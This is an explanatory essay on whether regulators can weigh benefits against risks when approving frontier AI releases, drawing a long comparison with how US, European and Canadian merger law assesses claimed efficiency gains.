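# Weighing benefits against risks in approving frontier AI releases, and whether regulators can do it

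## The release decision and two ways to make it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models on very large amounts of text and code, test them, and then release them. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, whether to a few chosen partners, to paying customers or to anyone who wants to download it. It is hard to predict whether a release will do more good than harm, because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company released only to a restricted group in April 2026, could find thousands of software flaws across the major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank survey of frontier AI law. A hospital's security staff can use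 a list of such flaws to repair them, but an attacker can use the same list to break into the hospital's network.

Developers have mostly made the release decision themselves. Under an approval regime, the law would forbid them to release a model until a public authority had allowed it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for such rules, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) contrasted licensing, which requires permission in advance, with ordinary enforcement, in which a supervisor penalises a company after it has broken a rule. Governments already use licensing for aircraft, power stations, medicines and banks. Anderljung and colleagues thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities, and possibly too burdensome for the models of 2023.

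As of early December 2026, no US statute requires approval before a frontier AI model is released. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, discussed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. The executive branch has held back releases without such a law. The Center for American Progress argues that this already amounts to licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article sharply critical of the administration.

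### What the authority can choose, and what it can undo

If a developer applies for permission to release a model it has trained and tested, the authority can allow the release, refuse it, delay it to run more tests, or allow it on conditions. Anderljung and colleagues expected conditional approval to be the right choice in many cases. For example, the developer might have to train the model further so that it declines dangerous requests. Another condition is staged release, in which the developer starts with a small group of users and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in the summer of 2026, at the government's request. The Economist, in *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026), describes a period of evaluation followed by staggered release to trusted institutions as the emerging norm.

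The form of release matters as much as the model, because it determines what anyone can still do if the decision was a mistake. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes four forms. In hosted inference, the model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. In on-device distribution, the model runs on the customer's hardware. In an open-weights release, the developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. An open-source release also includes the code and the training data.

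A hosted release is the easiest to reverse. The developer can tighten the safeguards overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew its Fable model in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on it. The controls were lifted on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed the model's protections. Some effects of a hosted release cannot be reversed, however. An attacker who used the model to find a software flaw still knows about the flaw after the model is withdrawn. Competitors can also train their own models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Anderljung and colleagues describe a Stanford team that tried to recreate ChatGPT this way in March 2023 for less than 600 dollars, although later research suggested that the method fell well short of the larger model.

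On-device distribution is harder to undo. The vendor can send out an update, but a determined owner may refuse it or extract the weights.

Publishing the weights is, in practice, irreversible. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues report, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. So even a restricted release of weights can turn into an unrestricted one, and anyone with a copy can alter the model, including its trained refusal of dangerous requests. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A developer can do that on its own servers but has no dependable way to do it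 to a copy on someone else's.

Refusing to approve a release also has limits, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and companies use new models internally before releasing them. For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues wanted to consider licences for development alongside licences for release.

### One model, two tests

The rule for the authority can take two basic forms. Under a balancing test, the authority decides each case by comparing the release's expected benefits with its expected harms. A bright-line prohibition bans any release that meets a stated factual condition, regardless of its benefits.

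Heron is an invented model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its developer wants to offer it as a hosted service. Over the first year, Heron would bring benefits worth 4 billion dollars, in flaws repaired and labour saved. It would also carry a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that would do 100 billion dollars of harm and would not otherwise have happened. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100 billion, or 2 billion dollars. The benefits are twice that, so under a balancing test the authority allows the release.

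A different law might forbid the release of any model that has taken over a simulated company network without human help in a prescribed test. Heron has done so, so the authority would refuse to approve it, even if the benefits were 40 billion dollars or the chance of an attack were one in a thousand.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If Heron had failed the network test but been very useful to fraudsters, the many small harms might have outweighed its benefits. In that case, an authority weighing benefits against harms would have blocked the release, while the prohibition would have allowed it.

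In practice, the two ways of deciding differ in how much the authority has to know. To balance benefits against risks, it must forecast the size of the benefit, the size of the harm and the probability of the harm. In Heron's case the decision changes at a probability of 4 per cent, so the authority needs estimates good enough to tell 2 per cent from 5 per cent, for an event that may have no close precedent. To apply the prohibition, it needs only the result of a test that somebody has already run. A badly designed test can miss an ability that the model has, but using its result doesn't require a forecast.

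A legislature that prohibits a class of models still weighs benefits against risks, but it does so once for the whole class, when it decides that models able to take over a network are not worth releasing. It will be wrong about some models in the class, and it accepts this in exchange for a rule that people can apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in general risk-management standards, in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk and then judges each risk against them. The standards differ on whether risk includes good outcomes. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk broadly enough to include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

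### Thresholds and presumptions

Most real proposals fall between the two. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule or safeguard starts to apply. A bright-line prohibition like the one that stopped Heron is a capability threshold with the most severe consequence, a ban, but other thresholds have much milder ones. If Heron crossed one of those, its developer might have to give outside testers access, guard the weights more closely or begin with a staged release. The executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attaches an even milder consequence, an invitation to give the government early access.

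Under a presumption, the authority instead treats a conclusion as settled until someone proves otherwise. Once Heron had taken over the simulated network, the authority would presume that releasing Heron would do more harm than good, and the developer could try to rebut that. The effect depends on how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption. If almost no evidence could overcome it, the presumption is effectively a prohibition. If a modest showing is enough, it is a balancing test that puts the developer at a slight disadvantage.

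### Proof and error

That makes the rules of proof at least as important as the choice of test. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a point. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how US courts might receive such laws, describes approval regulation as putting this burden on the developer, who must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before going to market. Under the US Constitution, however, Mark and Scher expect restrictions on open release or API access to count as a form of prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They think courts would probably still permit an approval scheme, but free-speech law may then put the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

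The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a point counts as shown. In most US civil cases a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. For some more serious matters courts require "clear and convincing" evidence. This standard has no official numerical threshold, but commentators often put it at around a 75 per cent probability.

Suppose the experts on Heron disagree about the chance of an attack. After hearing them, the authority is 70 per cent confident that the chance is 2 per cent, as before, and the release then yields a net gain of 2 billion dollars. But it assigns a 30 per cent probability to the chance being 10 per cent, which would bring the expected harm to 10 billion dollars and make the release a net loss of 6 billion.

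For the same model and evidence, the decision depends on who must prove what, and to what standard. If the developer must show that the release is more likely than not to be beneficial, a 70 per cent chance of benefit is enough, and it may release Heron. If the developer must show this by clear and convincing evidence, 70 per cent is not enough, and it may not release Heron. If the government must show that the release is more likely than not to be harmful, a 30 per cent chance of harm is not enough, and the developer may release Heron.

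An authority can err by allowing a harmful release or by blocking a beneficial one. Here the first error costs 6 billion dollars and the second costs 2 billion. Allowing Heron therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6, or minus 0.4 billion dollars, even though the release is probably beneficial. The more-likely-than-not standard would still approve it, because that standard treats the two errors as equally expensive. The confidence the authority should require is the cost of wrongly allowing a release divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 6 / (6 + 2), or 75 per cent. When a wrongful release might cost a hundred times as much as a wrongful refusal, the formula gives about 99 per cent, and very few developers could prove anything about a new model to that standard.

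People disagree about how lopsided the harms of the two errors are. Mark and Scher stress the danger of allowing too much. Governments have usually regulated a technology after a catastrophe, as the United States did when it created its aviation regulator following a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that with an AI system beyond human control, there may be no chance to learn afterwards. The Economist stresses the danger of restricting too much. It argues that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would gain great power, and society would face one sudden jump in capability when the models were eventually released. China's best models, most of them open-weight, are only months behind in any case.

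The Economist's argument is good against long or permanent blocks but much weaker against short delays. If Heron's benefits arrive evenly through the year, a month's wait forgoes about a third of a billion dollars, and a month of testing might well settle whether the chance of an attack is 2 per cent or 10. The case for waiting is strongest when the developer wants to publish the weights, because the authority can later reverse a refusal but not the release.

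The two errors also differ in who notices them. An attack that a released model made possible has identifiable victims and leads to an inquiry, while patients who would have benefited from a blocked model never learn of the loss. This gives an official who wants to avoid controversy a reason to refuse approval. But the developer of a blocked model knows what it has lost and can pay lawyers to argue its case.

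### Why merger review is a useful comparison

Competition authorities have faced a similar decision for decades. In the United States and the European Union, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the authority and wait. The authority must then predict whether the merged company would raise prices or let its products get worse. The companies may reply with an efficiency defence, the argument that the merger's cost savings or other gains outweigh the harm to competition. Both the harm and the savings are forecasts, and the companies that want the deal hold most of the evidence for the savings.

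An AI developer seeking approval would be in much the same position. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. The Economist also judges that the private sector knows more than governments do about evaluating models. But a regulator can test a model before deciding whether to approve it, which isn't possible with a merger. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements with several leading developers to do such testing. Testing helps more with dangers than with benefits, though. An evaluator can see whether Heron breaks into a network, but not how many hospitals would have used it to repair their own networks.

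In most other respects, the competition authority has the easier job. The harm it worries about is mostly financial, measured in the same units as the savings, and falls on customers in a market the authority can define. A court can order a bad merger undone, at some expense. The harm from a frontier model may include deaths, may fall on people who never used the model, and may come from weights that nobody can recall. If competition authorities struggle to decide how much weight to give the gains companies promise, even with decades of practice and both harms and gains measured in money, a regulator of AI releases should expect to struggle at least as much.

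## How merger law weighs gains against harm

Two firms make the same product at a cost of 100 dollars a unit, including a normal return on capital. Together they sell 100 units at that price. After they merge, customers have fewer sellers to choose from, and the merged firm raises the price to 110 dollars and sells only 90 units. But the merger also lets the firm move production into one modern plant and make each unit more cheaply. Whether the merger is good depends on how large the saving is and who has to benefit from it.

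Williamson (1968), in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*, supplied the calculation that economists still start from. Its result was close to the opposite of what people in the US Justice Department's antitrust division tended to assume, which was that even a small loss of competition would far outweigh any saving. Oliver Williamson had advised the division's head in the two preceding years, and he recalled this assumption in *Economies as an Antitrust Defense Revisited* (Williamson, 1977).

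### How small a saving can be enough

Ten units go unsold after the price rise. The customers who would have bought them valued them at between 100 and 110 dollars each, or 105 on average, and each unit would have cost 100 dollars to make. Each lost sale therefore loses about 5 dollars of value, or 50 dollars in all. Economists call this a deadweight loss, because nobody gains what these customers lose. Customers also pay 900 dollars more than before for the 90 units that still sell, but the firm receives that money, so in Williamson's model this is a transfer with no net effect. The saving has to outweigh only the 50 dollars, which is about 0.56 dollars for each of the 90 units, or a little more than half a per cent of the cost of making one.

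In general, the merger does more good than harm if the saving per unit, multiplied by the new quantity, exceeds half the price rise multiplied by the fall in quantity. In percentages, the condition is:

saving / cost > ½ × elasticity × (price rise / old price)² × (old quantity / new quantity)

The elasticity, here 1, is the percentage by which purchases fall for each 1 per cent rise in price. The required saving is small because the price rise is squared, and squaring a small fraction makes it much smaller. The 1968 article left out the last factor. Williamson later restored it, which raised the saving needed to offset a 20 per cent price rise from 4 per cent to 5.76 per cent when the elasticity is 2.

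Williamson called the model "naive" and listed several corrections, some of them large. If the firms were already charging 100 dollars for something that cost 90 to make, each lost sale adds a 10-dollar margin to the loss, so the total rises from 50 to 150 and the required saving triples. If rivals follow the price rise, the harm spreads across the whole market while only the merged firm saves, so a firm with half the sales needs twice the saving. A merger may also weaken the pressure to improve. In one of his examples, a slowdown in annual productivity growth from 3 per cent to 2 is enough to cancel an immediate cost saving of 10 per cent.

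### Whose gains count

The customers who still buy the product have lost 900 dollars, and they may not care that somebody else has gained it. Williamson's calculation uses a total welfare standard, which adds up everybody's gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. Under a consumer welfare standard, the authority asks whether the firm's customers end up worse off.

For the example merger to pass that standard, the saving must bring the price back down to 100 dollars. Firms normally keep part of what they save. If this one passes on half, it needs to save 20 dollars a unit to undo the 10-dollar price rise. That is a fifth of its production cost and 36 times the saving that was enough for the same merger under the earlier standard.

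An authority could also take a position in between and give customers' losses some extra weight. Williamson pointed out that even a slight extra weight can change the result, because the transfer is usually much larger than the deadweight loss. In the example, customers lose 950 dollars and the firm gains 900 from the higher price. If each dollar customers lose counts as 1.10, their loss comes to 1,045 dollars, and savings must cover the difference of 145. That takes savings of 1.61 dollars a unit instead of 0.56.

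Williamson was inclined to leave questions of distribution to taxes and public spending. He later added that profits reach other people through taxes, dividends and reinvestment, and that customers are sometimes richer than the people who sell to them. This argument depends on how well the tax system compensates the people who lose out, which a competition authority doesn't control. Williamson also conceded that transfers from customers to firms can breed social discontent, and thought this might be the most fundamental reason to treat firms' claims sceptically.

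Most jurisdictions use the consumer standard, though Canada was for many years the best-known exception. In *Efficiencies in Merger control*, a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, García Pabón (2025) describes the usual benchmark, which is that a merger should leave customers in the affected market no worse off. Gains to customers in other markets usually don't count.

Under this standard the authority never has to weigh one group's gain against another group's loss, because a merger that would raise prices passes only if its savings fully reverse the rise, leaving no harm to outweigh. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp gives the example of a merger likely to raise prices by 3 per cent. Under the Merger Guidelines that the US agencies issued in 2023, the firms would have to show savings that completely reverse the increase. In practice, lawyers who speak of balancing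 are mostly arguing about whether the harm will happen at all. A regulator of AI releases would likewise have to choose whether to let benefits to a model's users make up for harm to other people, or to count only the benefits that reduce that harm.

### The Supreme Court against the defence

The main US merger statute, section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" and does not mention savings. Congress broadened the section in 1950, and the first cases under the new version reached the Supreme Court in the early 1960s. At that time the Court preferred flat rules to case-by-case balancing wherever possible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Merger Guidelines And The Integration Of Efficiencies Into Antitrust Review*.

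In Brown Shoe (1962), the Court accepted that a shoe manufacturer with its own shops could sell its brands more cheaply than independent retailers, and counted this against the merger. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect small, locally owned businesses and had accepted that prices might sometimes be higher as a result.

Philadelphia National Bank (1963) concerned a merger that would have given one bank more than 30 per cent of a concentrated market. The Court held that such a merger was so likely to harm competition that judges must block it unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise. It also held that a harmful merger could not be saved by a finding that it might be beneficial "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

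Four years later the Court ruled against Procter & Gamble's purchase of Clorox, which made bleach. Procter & Gamble bought so much advertising that it got volume discounts, so it could advertise bleach more cheaply than Clorox could alone. The Court wrote that "possible economies cannot be used as a defense to illegality", since Congress had struck the balance in favour of competition. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but would have let firms in some mergers prove savings that could be weighed against the harm. He thought Procter & Gamble's savings didn't qualify, because a volume discount only moves money from the seller of advertising to the buyer, without saving any resources.

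Williamson asked what calculation Congress had used to strike that balance. He argued that ignoring savings is itself a particularly severe judgement about them, because it means assuming in advance that they can never be large enough to outweigh the harm.

Some of the best-known defenders of a fixed rule thought the Court was blocking far too many mergers. Robert Bork and Richard Posner, of the Chicago School of antitrust, believed that mergers often made firms more efficient, but they did not trust courts to measure the savings in a particular case. Posner called such questions "intractable subjects for litigation". Their school preferred to raise the market-share thresholds so that more mergers would go through without anyone having to prove a saving. Williamson replied that a threshold sorts out the easy cases but treats the mixed ones, which involve both a real saving and a real loss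 of competition, arbitrarily. He was right about the mixed cases, but courts might not do any better with them, and by 1977 Williamson himself doubted that they would take on a full calculation of net benefits.

The antitrust division's first Merger Guidelines, issued in 1968, made an exception for savings, but only in "exceptional circumstances". The Guidelines gave three reasons for keeping the exception narrow. Officials would rarely challenge mergers between firms too small to be efficient, firms could normally achieve the same economies by growing, and claims about savings were very hard to check. The Supreme Court loosened its approach in General Dynamics (1974), where it let two coal producers show that their market shares gave a misleading picture of their future strength. Later versions of the Guidelines, especially those of 1984 and 1997, made savings a regular part of the analysis.

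The Supreme Court has never approved an efficiency defence or overruled the cases of the 1960s. Lower courts that want to consider savings often rely on the antitrust scholars Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, who noted that the Court in Procter & Gamble had rejected only "possible" economies. On this reading, a firm with convincing proof of savings may still succeed.

### Three steps and a sliding scale

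Most lower courts now follow a procedure from *U.S. v. Baker Hughes, Inc.* (1990), a case about drilling rigs. Judge Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The government begins by showing that the merger would leave the market too concentrated. It usually does this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two merge, the index rises to 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750. If the merger raises the index by enough, and to a high enough level, the court presumes that it will substantially lessen competition.

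The firms must then produce evidence that the presumption is wrong in their case. If they succeed, the government must produce further evidence of harm. The ultimate burden of proof, which lawyers call the burden of persuasion, stays with the government throughout.

In Baker Hughes, the court allowed a merger between two rig makers that had a combined 76 per cent of US sales in 1988. American customers bought only 38 rigs that year, so a single large order could move a seller from last place to first. The customers were also experts who collected confidential bids, and foreign makers could enter the market if prices rose. The decision did not rest on savings from the merger, although Judge Thomas's opinion listed efficiencies among the factors that can rebut the presumption of harm to competition.

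The government had argued that the firms needed to make a "clear" showing. Thomas rejected this because a firm that must clearly disprove future harm has in effect taken over the government's burden of persuasion. He thought this would be especially unfair when the government could raise the presumption with only market-share statistics. The same objection would apply if a regulator presumed against releasing an AI model on the basis of a single capability test. But Thomas also said that the stronger the government's opening evidence, the more evidence the firms must produce to overcome it.

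### Heinz and the shrinking saving

Courts have required substantial proof from firms that defend a merger by claiming it will save money. In *Federal Trade Commission v. University Health, Inc.* (1991), a hospital case, the Eleventh Circuit required proof of significant economies that would ultimately benefit competition and therefore consumers.

The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. H.J. Heinz Co* (2001) shows that a promising claim can fail under close examination. Three companies sold almost all the jarred baby food in the United States. Gerber had 65 per cent of the market, Heinz 17.4 and Beech-Nut 15.4. Heinz wanted to buy Beech-Nut, close its 1907 factory and move production to a Heinz plant in Pittsburgh that was running at 40 per cent of capacity. The companies argued that together they could finally challenge Gerber. The trial judge agreed and thought the merger would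 probably increase competition.

The companies' main claim was that the merger would cut the cost of processing Beech-Nut's baby food by 43 per cent. On appeal, the judges noted that processing was only part of the cost of making the food. The saving was 22.3 per cent of all the manufacturing costs that vary with output. That figure covered only Beech-Nut's half of the business, whereas the merged company would compete with its whole output. The companies' lawyer could not suggest a formula for calculating the saving across both product lines. If the two lines had similar volumes and costs, as their market shares suggest, it would have been around 11 per cent.

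Heinz also promised better products with Beech-Nut's recipes. But nobody had asked whether Heinz could improve its own recipes for less than the $185 million it was offering for Beech-Nut. Its lawyer conceded that the taste of Heinz's baby food could be improved.

The claim about innovation also failed. An expert testified that new products succeed only if at least 70 per cent of supermarkets carry the brand, a level neither company could reach alone. The evidence was a graph of revenue from 27 grocery products launched in a single year, which didn't show whether any of them made a profit.

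The appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction to stop the merger until the Federal Trade Commission could hold a full hearing. To get the injunction, the Commission only had to raise serious questions about the merger. The court did not find that the savings were imaginary, and it left the Commission free to accept them later.

### What a claimed saving has to pass

Authorities differ in detail, but García Pabón finds that most apply much the same tests.

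A saving must be verifiable, meaning that someone other than the firms can check that it is likely and roughly how large it will be. Some authorities ask whether an independent person could reach the same conclusion from the firms' material. The most persuasive documents are those the firms wrote in the ordinary course of business, before they had a regulator to convince, because a company that uses a cost model to run its factories presumably believes it. Documents the firms prepared for the review carry less weight, and so do experts who work for them. Authorities also consider whom a document was written for. A presentation to investors may focus on higher prices, while a memo to staff may show that the savings come from job cuts.

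Past mergers also show whether similar firms achieved what they promised and how long it took. A detailed economic model can help estimate the saving, but it may rest on so many assumptions that a judge can't follow it.

Timing is part of the same test, because prices can rise as soon as the merger closes and later savings don't help customers in the meantime. Brazil's guidelines require savings within two years. In the United Kingdom, the mobile operators Vodafone and Three expected to need about eight years to join their networks. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that a combined network would be better, but doubted that it would hold prices down in the early years or that the companies would keep investing once they had permission. In December 2024 it approved the merger under enforceable conditions that require the companies to build the network on the schedule they forecast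 and hold certain prices for at least three years.

The saving must also be merger-specific, meaning that the firms could not practicably get it without merging. Williamson explained that if a firm could cut its costs within a few years by growing, the merger only brings the saving forward, whereas the loss of competition continues. Suppose the annual saving is three times the annual deadweight loss, and future amounts are discounted at 10 per cent a year. The merger is then worth allowing only if the firm would otherwise have needed more than four years to make the saving. If the saving is only one and a half times the loss, the threshold is eleven years.

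To meet this test, firms have to rule out the realistic alternatives, such as expansion, a joint venture, a licence or a merger with another firm. Showing that the alternatives would cost more or be more awkward is not enough. When two hospitals in the Dutch province of Zeeland wanted to merge in 2009, they said they needed more patients to support specialist treatments. The competition authority consulted two health regulators, surveyed hospitals elsewhere and commissioned an outside study. The study found a separate alternative for each of the hospitals' problems but concluded that the merger was the best way to solve them together. The authority accepted the hospitals' claim.

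Whether a merger's claimed benefits are accepted can depend on local facts. T-Mobile and Sprint told a US court that combining their radio spectrum would increase capacity. Opponents replied that the companies could buy more spectrum at auction. The court accepted the claim because the government had no auction scheduled and the companies might not have won one. The European Commission rejected a similar claim from H3G and Orange because operators in Europe often shared networks without merging. Internal documents also suggested that Orange might be willing to share a network with another company.

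Authorities do not count a saving that comes from selling less. In the opening example, the merged firm makes 10 fewer units and so spends 1,000 dollars less on production. The firm would record this as a lower cost, but it comes from the same cut in output that harms customers, who go without products they valued at more than 1,000 dollars. Authorities also leave out tax savings, because the public loses what the firm gains.

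If the authority applies a consumer standard, the firms have to show that customers will receive enough of the saving. In economic theory, even a monopolist usually finds it profitable to pass on part of a cost reduction, but this applies mainly to variable costs, which rise with each additional unit sold. A parcel company that uses less fuel on each delivery has a reason to charge less for the next one, whereas employing fewer people at headquarters doesn't change what the next delivery costs. The European Commission blocked the merger of UPS and TNT in 2013, partly because many of the claimed savings were in administration and other fixed costs. When it reviewed FedEx's purchase of TNT two years later, it accepted the savings, most of which came from pick-up, delivery and fuel.

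Finally, the saving must be large enough to offset the harm. Where the authority has estimated a price rise, economists can put the cost saving into the same model and see whether the rise disappears. Without an estimate, the authority has to make a rougher judgement, sometimes with help from outsiders. In 2022 Australia's competition authority asked for public comments on a plan by the telecoms companies Telstra and TPG to share spectrum. Some replies supported the companies' claims, but others predicted that service would improve only briefly because the companies would have less reason to keep investing. The authority, which already had the same worry, refused permission.

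Gains from research and innovation can be the largest, but they do badly on most of these tests. They arrive late, nobody can measure them accurately in advance, and the firms could often get them without merging, through a licence or a joint project. AI developers promise many benefits of this kind.

### Why the firms carry the burden

In every OECD country, merging firms have to prove the savings they claim. The usual reason is that they have the information. Williamson noted that an authority can find out market shares about as easily as the firms can, but it cannot see inside their factories and accounts. The firms can choose which figures to disclose, and in an adversarial proceeding nobody expects them to volunteer unhelpful ones. If the authority had to disprove every claimed saving, it would first have to discover what the firms had left out.

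Bork objected that many real efficiencies are difficult to prove, so putting the burden of proof on the firms will block some good mergers. Hovenkamp argues that savings are often easier to assess than harm. If two small medical practices want to share equipment and staff, the saving is much the same in a small town as in New York City, whereas the effect on competition depends on the whole local market. Both points may be true, but they don't make a strong case for moving the burden. If a saving is easy to assess from inside the firm, the firm should be able to document it. Williamson proposed a compromise in which more speculative savings would have to meet a higher minimum, which would come down as measurement improved.

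The burden also grows with the expected harm, partly because of the arithmetic. If the merged firm in the opening example raises its price by 20 dollars instead of 10 and sales fall by 20 units, the deadweight loss rises from 50 dollars to 200. The firm must then save 2.50 dollars on each of the remaining 80 units to offset the loss, four and a half times as much as before. Under the consumer standard, if the firm still passes on half, the required saving doubles to 40 dollars per unit.

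The other reason is that a firm's promises are weaker evidence when the merger leaves few rivals, because the firm is then under less pressure to carry out its plans or share the proceeds. In Heinz, the concentration index for baby food stood at 4,775, and the merger would have added 510 points. The guidelines of the time presumed harm from an increase of 100 in a market above 1,800. The court therefore asked for "extraordinary" efficiencies, and cited the agencies' view that savings almost never justify a merger to monopoly or near-monopoly.

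The judges in Heinz also considered what would happen if they were wrong. If they blocked the merger and it later proved lawful, the companies could still merge and make most of the savings, because Beech-Nut's recipes and brand would still exist. But if they allowed it and it proved unlawful, the Beech-Nut factory would already have closed, and no court could realistically bring back the competitor.

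## How often efficiency claims have succeeded, and why so rarely

Heinz's defeat was typical. When the OECD's competition committee first discussed the savings from mergers in 1995, it found surprisingly few decisions in which they had determined the outcome. Thirty years later García Pabón came to the same conclusion. Most merger laws let firms argue that savings outweigh the harm, but the argument almost never decides a case. Authorities that accept it usually have other reasons to approve the merger.

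García Pabón found no US court that had allowed an otherwise illegal merger because of its savings alone. As of April 2025, the most recent US ruling in which savings played a key role was the 2020 T-Mobile and Sprint decision. According to the economics consultancy Analysis Group (2026), the European Commission's competition department has never formally cleared a merger solely because of its savings.

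A claim can also succeed in weaker senses. Officials may believe that a saving is real but too small to matter, or they may count it as one of several reasons to approve. Studies define success differently, and the success rate falls steeply as the definition gets stricter.

### Inside the Federal Trade Commission

The most detailed count comes from *Merger Efficiencies at the Federal Trade Commission 1997–2007* (Coate and Heimert, 2009). Coate and Heimert worked at the Commission as an economist and a lawyer, so they could read the confidential memoranda in which staff advise the commissioners. They studied 186 mergers that had been investigated in depth, which in the United States begins when the agency sends the firms a "second request" for documents and data. For most mergers, the Commission's lawyers wrote one memorandum and its economists another. Research assistants recorded every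 saving mentioned in the memoranda, whether the staff accepted it, and what objections the staff raised.

At least one memorandum discussed savings in 147 of the 186 cases. The firms were not claiming trivial amounts. Where the memoranda gave a figure, the median claim was an annual saving worth just under 5 per cent of the value of the deal. Coate and Heimert's counts for the two groups of staff were:

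| Staff | Claims discussed | Accepted | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 342 | 29 (8%) | 109 (32%) | 204 (60%) |
| Economists | 311 | 84 (27%) | 37 (12%) | 190 (61%) |

The economists accepted claims at more than three times the lawyers' rate, and not only because the two groups looked at different claims. Of the 84 claims that the economists accepted, the lawyers accepted 19, made no objection to 26, raised doubts about 29 and rejected 10. Coate and Heimert speculate that the economists asked whether a saving was plausible, while the lawyers asked whether the evidence for it would hold up in court. If so, many of the claims that failed with the lawyers were believable but hard to prove.

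Both groups complained most often that they could not verify a claim. The lawyers raised this objection to 187 of the 313 claims they did not accept, and the economists to 118 of 227. The next most common objection was that the firms could get the saving without merging. The two groups often disagreed even about verification. When the economists examined a claim that the lawyers doubted could be verified, they shared the doubt 43 per cent of the time and accepted the claim 25 per cent of the time.

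Both groups accepted savings in fixed costs about as often as savings in variable costs, although the theory favors variable-cost savings because they are more likely to reach customers.

Many claims went undecided because the firms settled with the Commission in 121 of the 186 cases, typically by agreeing to changes that removed the threat to competition. Such settlements often let firms keep most of their savings, so nobody needs to rule on whether the savings were real. The lawyers' memoranda averaged 12 pages on savings when the Commission was preparing to go to court, but only 3 when the case settled.

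The acceptance of a claim also doesn't show that the claim got the merger approved. The lawyers accepted 15 per cent of claims in cases that the Commission closed without taking action, compared with 4 per cent in cases that settled. For the economists, the figures were 37 and 18 per cent. The savings may have helped persuade the Commission to close those cases, but it is just as possible that staff who saw little harm in a merger had no reason to dispute its claimed benefits. Coate and Heimert could not tell, because the memoranda rarely showed how much of a claimed saving staff accepted or how they weighed it against the harm.

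### The European record

García Pabón reports on Nilausen's study of European Commission decisions between 2012 and 2023, which counted cases instead of individual claims. Firms claimed efficiencies in 31 cases, and the Commission did not dismiss the claims in 8 of them. In some of the others, the efficiencies still influenced the assessment although they had not met all the requirements.

The firms' claims had some success in about a quarter of the cases Nilausen studied, but no merger has yet been cleared because of savings alone. The Commission's decision on Korsnäs and AD Cartonboard, two makers of carton board, shows how both can be true. The Commission recognised that the merger would save on inputs and improve products and research, but did not think these gains were enough to remove its concerns. The merged company would also have a wider range of products, which would help it compete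 more effectively. Together, the gains and the wider range persuaded the Commission to clear the merger.

### Two mergers of mobile networks

In 2019 a group of American states sued to stop T-Mobile from merging with Sprint, a deal that would reduce the number of national mobile networks from four to three. A federal court in New York allowed the merger in 2020 and accepted the companies' claim about spectrum. García Pabón cites that claim as an example of evidence built on testable and reasonably robust assumptions.

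Savings were still only part of the reason, since the judge also considered Sprint's weakness as a competitor and a plan to turn Dish, a satellite television company, into a new fourth network. It is impossible to know whether the companies would have won on savings alone.

Efficiency gains came closer to deciding the British merger of Vodafone and Three, which also reduced the number of networks from four to three. The Competition and Markets Authority believed the merger would produce a better network but had doubts about short-term prices and continued investment. It had found little evidence that extra capacity affected what the companies charged in the short run, so the gains would not have offset the immediate pressure to raise prices.

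The authority addressed both doubts with binding conditions. It expected the new network to be affecting prices by the time the three-year price commitments ran out, and it fixed the construction plan down to the number of sites. García Pabón describes the result as a clearance based on efficiencies.

The conditions oblige the companies to build the network, so the authority no longer has to predict whether they will want to. It must still be right that the network will be good for customers, and somebody has to check for eight years that the companies are complying. The method also suits only some kinds of gain, because a company can promise to build a mast that an inspector can go and look at, but it can't promise in the same way that its researchers will discover something.

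### Canada's experiment with full balancing

Canada went further than any of these authorities. In 1986 its parliament wrote into the Competition Act an exception, section 96, for mergers whose gains in efficiency would be greater than, and would offset, their harm to competition. The argument was that a small, open economy needed firms large enough to compete abroad, even if that meant fewer competitors at home. The Competition Tribunal, a specialised court, therefore had to make the comparison that Williamson had described and American judges had avoided. The Competition Bureau, which investigates mergers, presented evidence of the harm, the firms presented evidence of the savings, and the Tribunal weighed the two.

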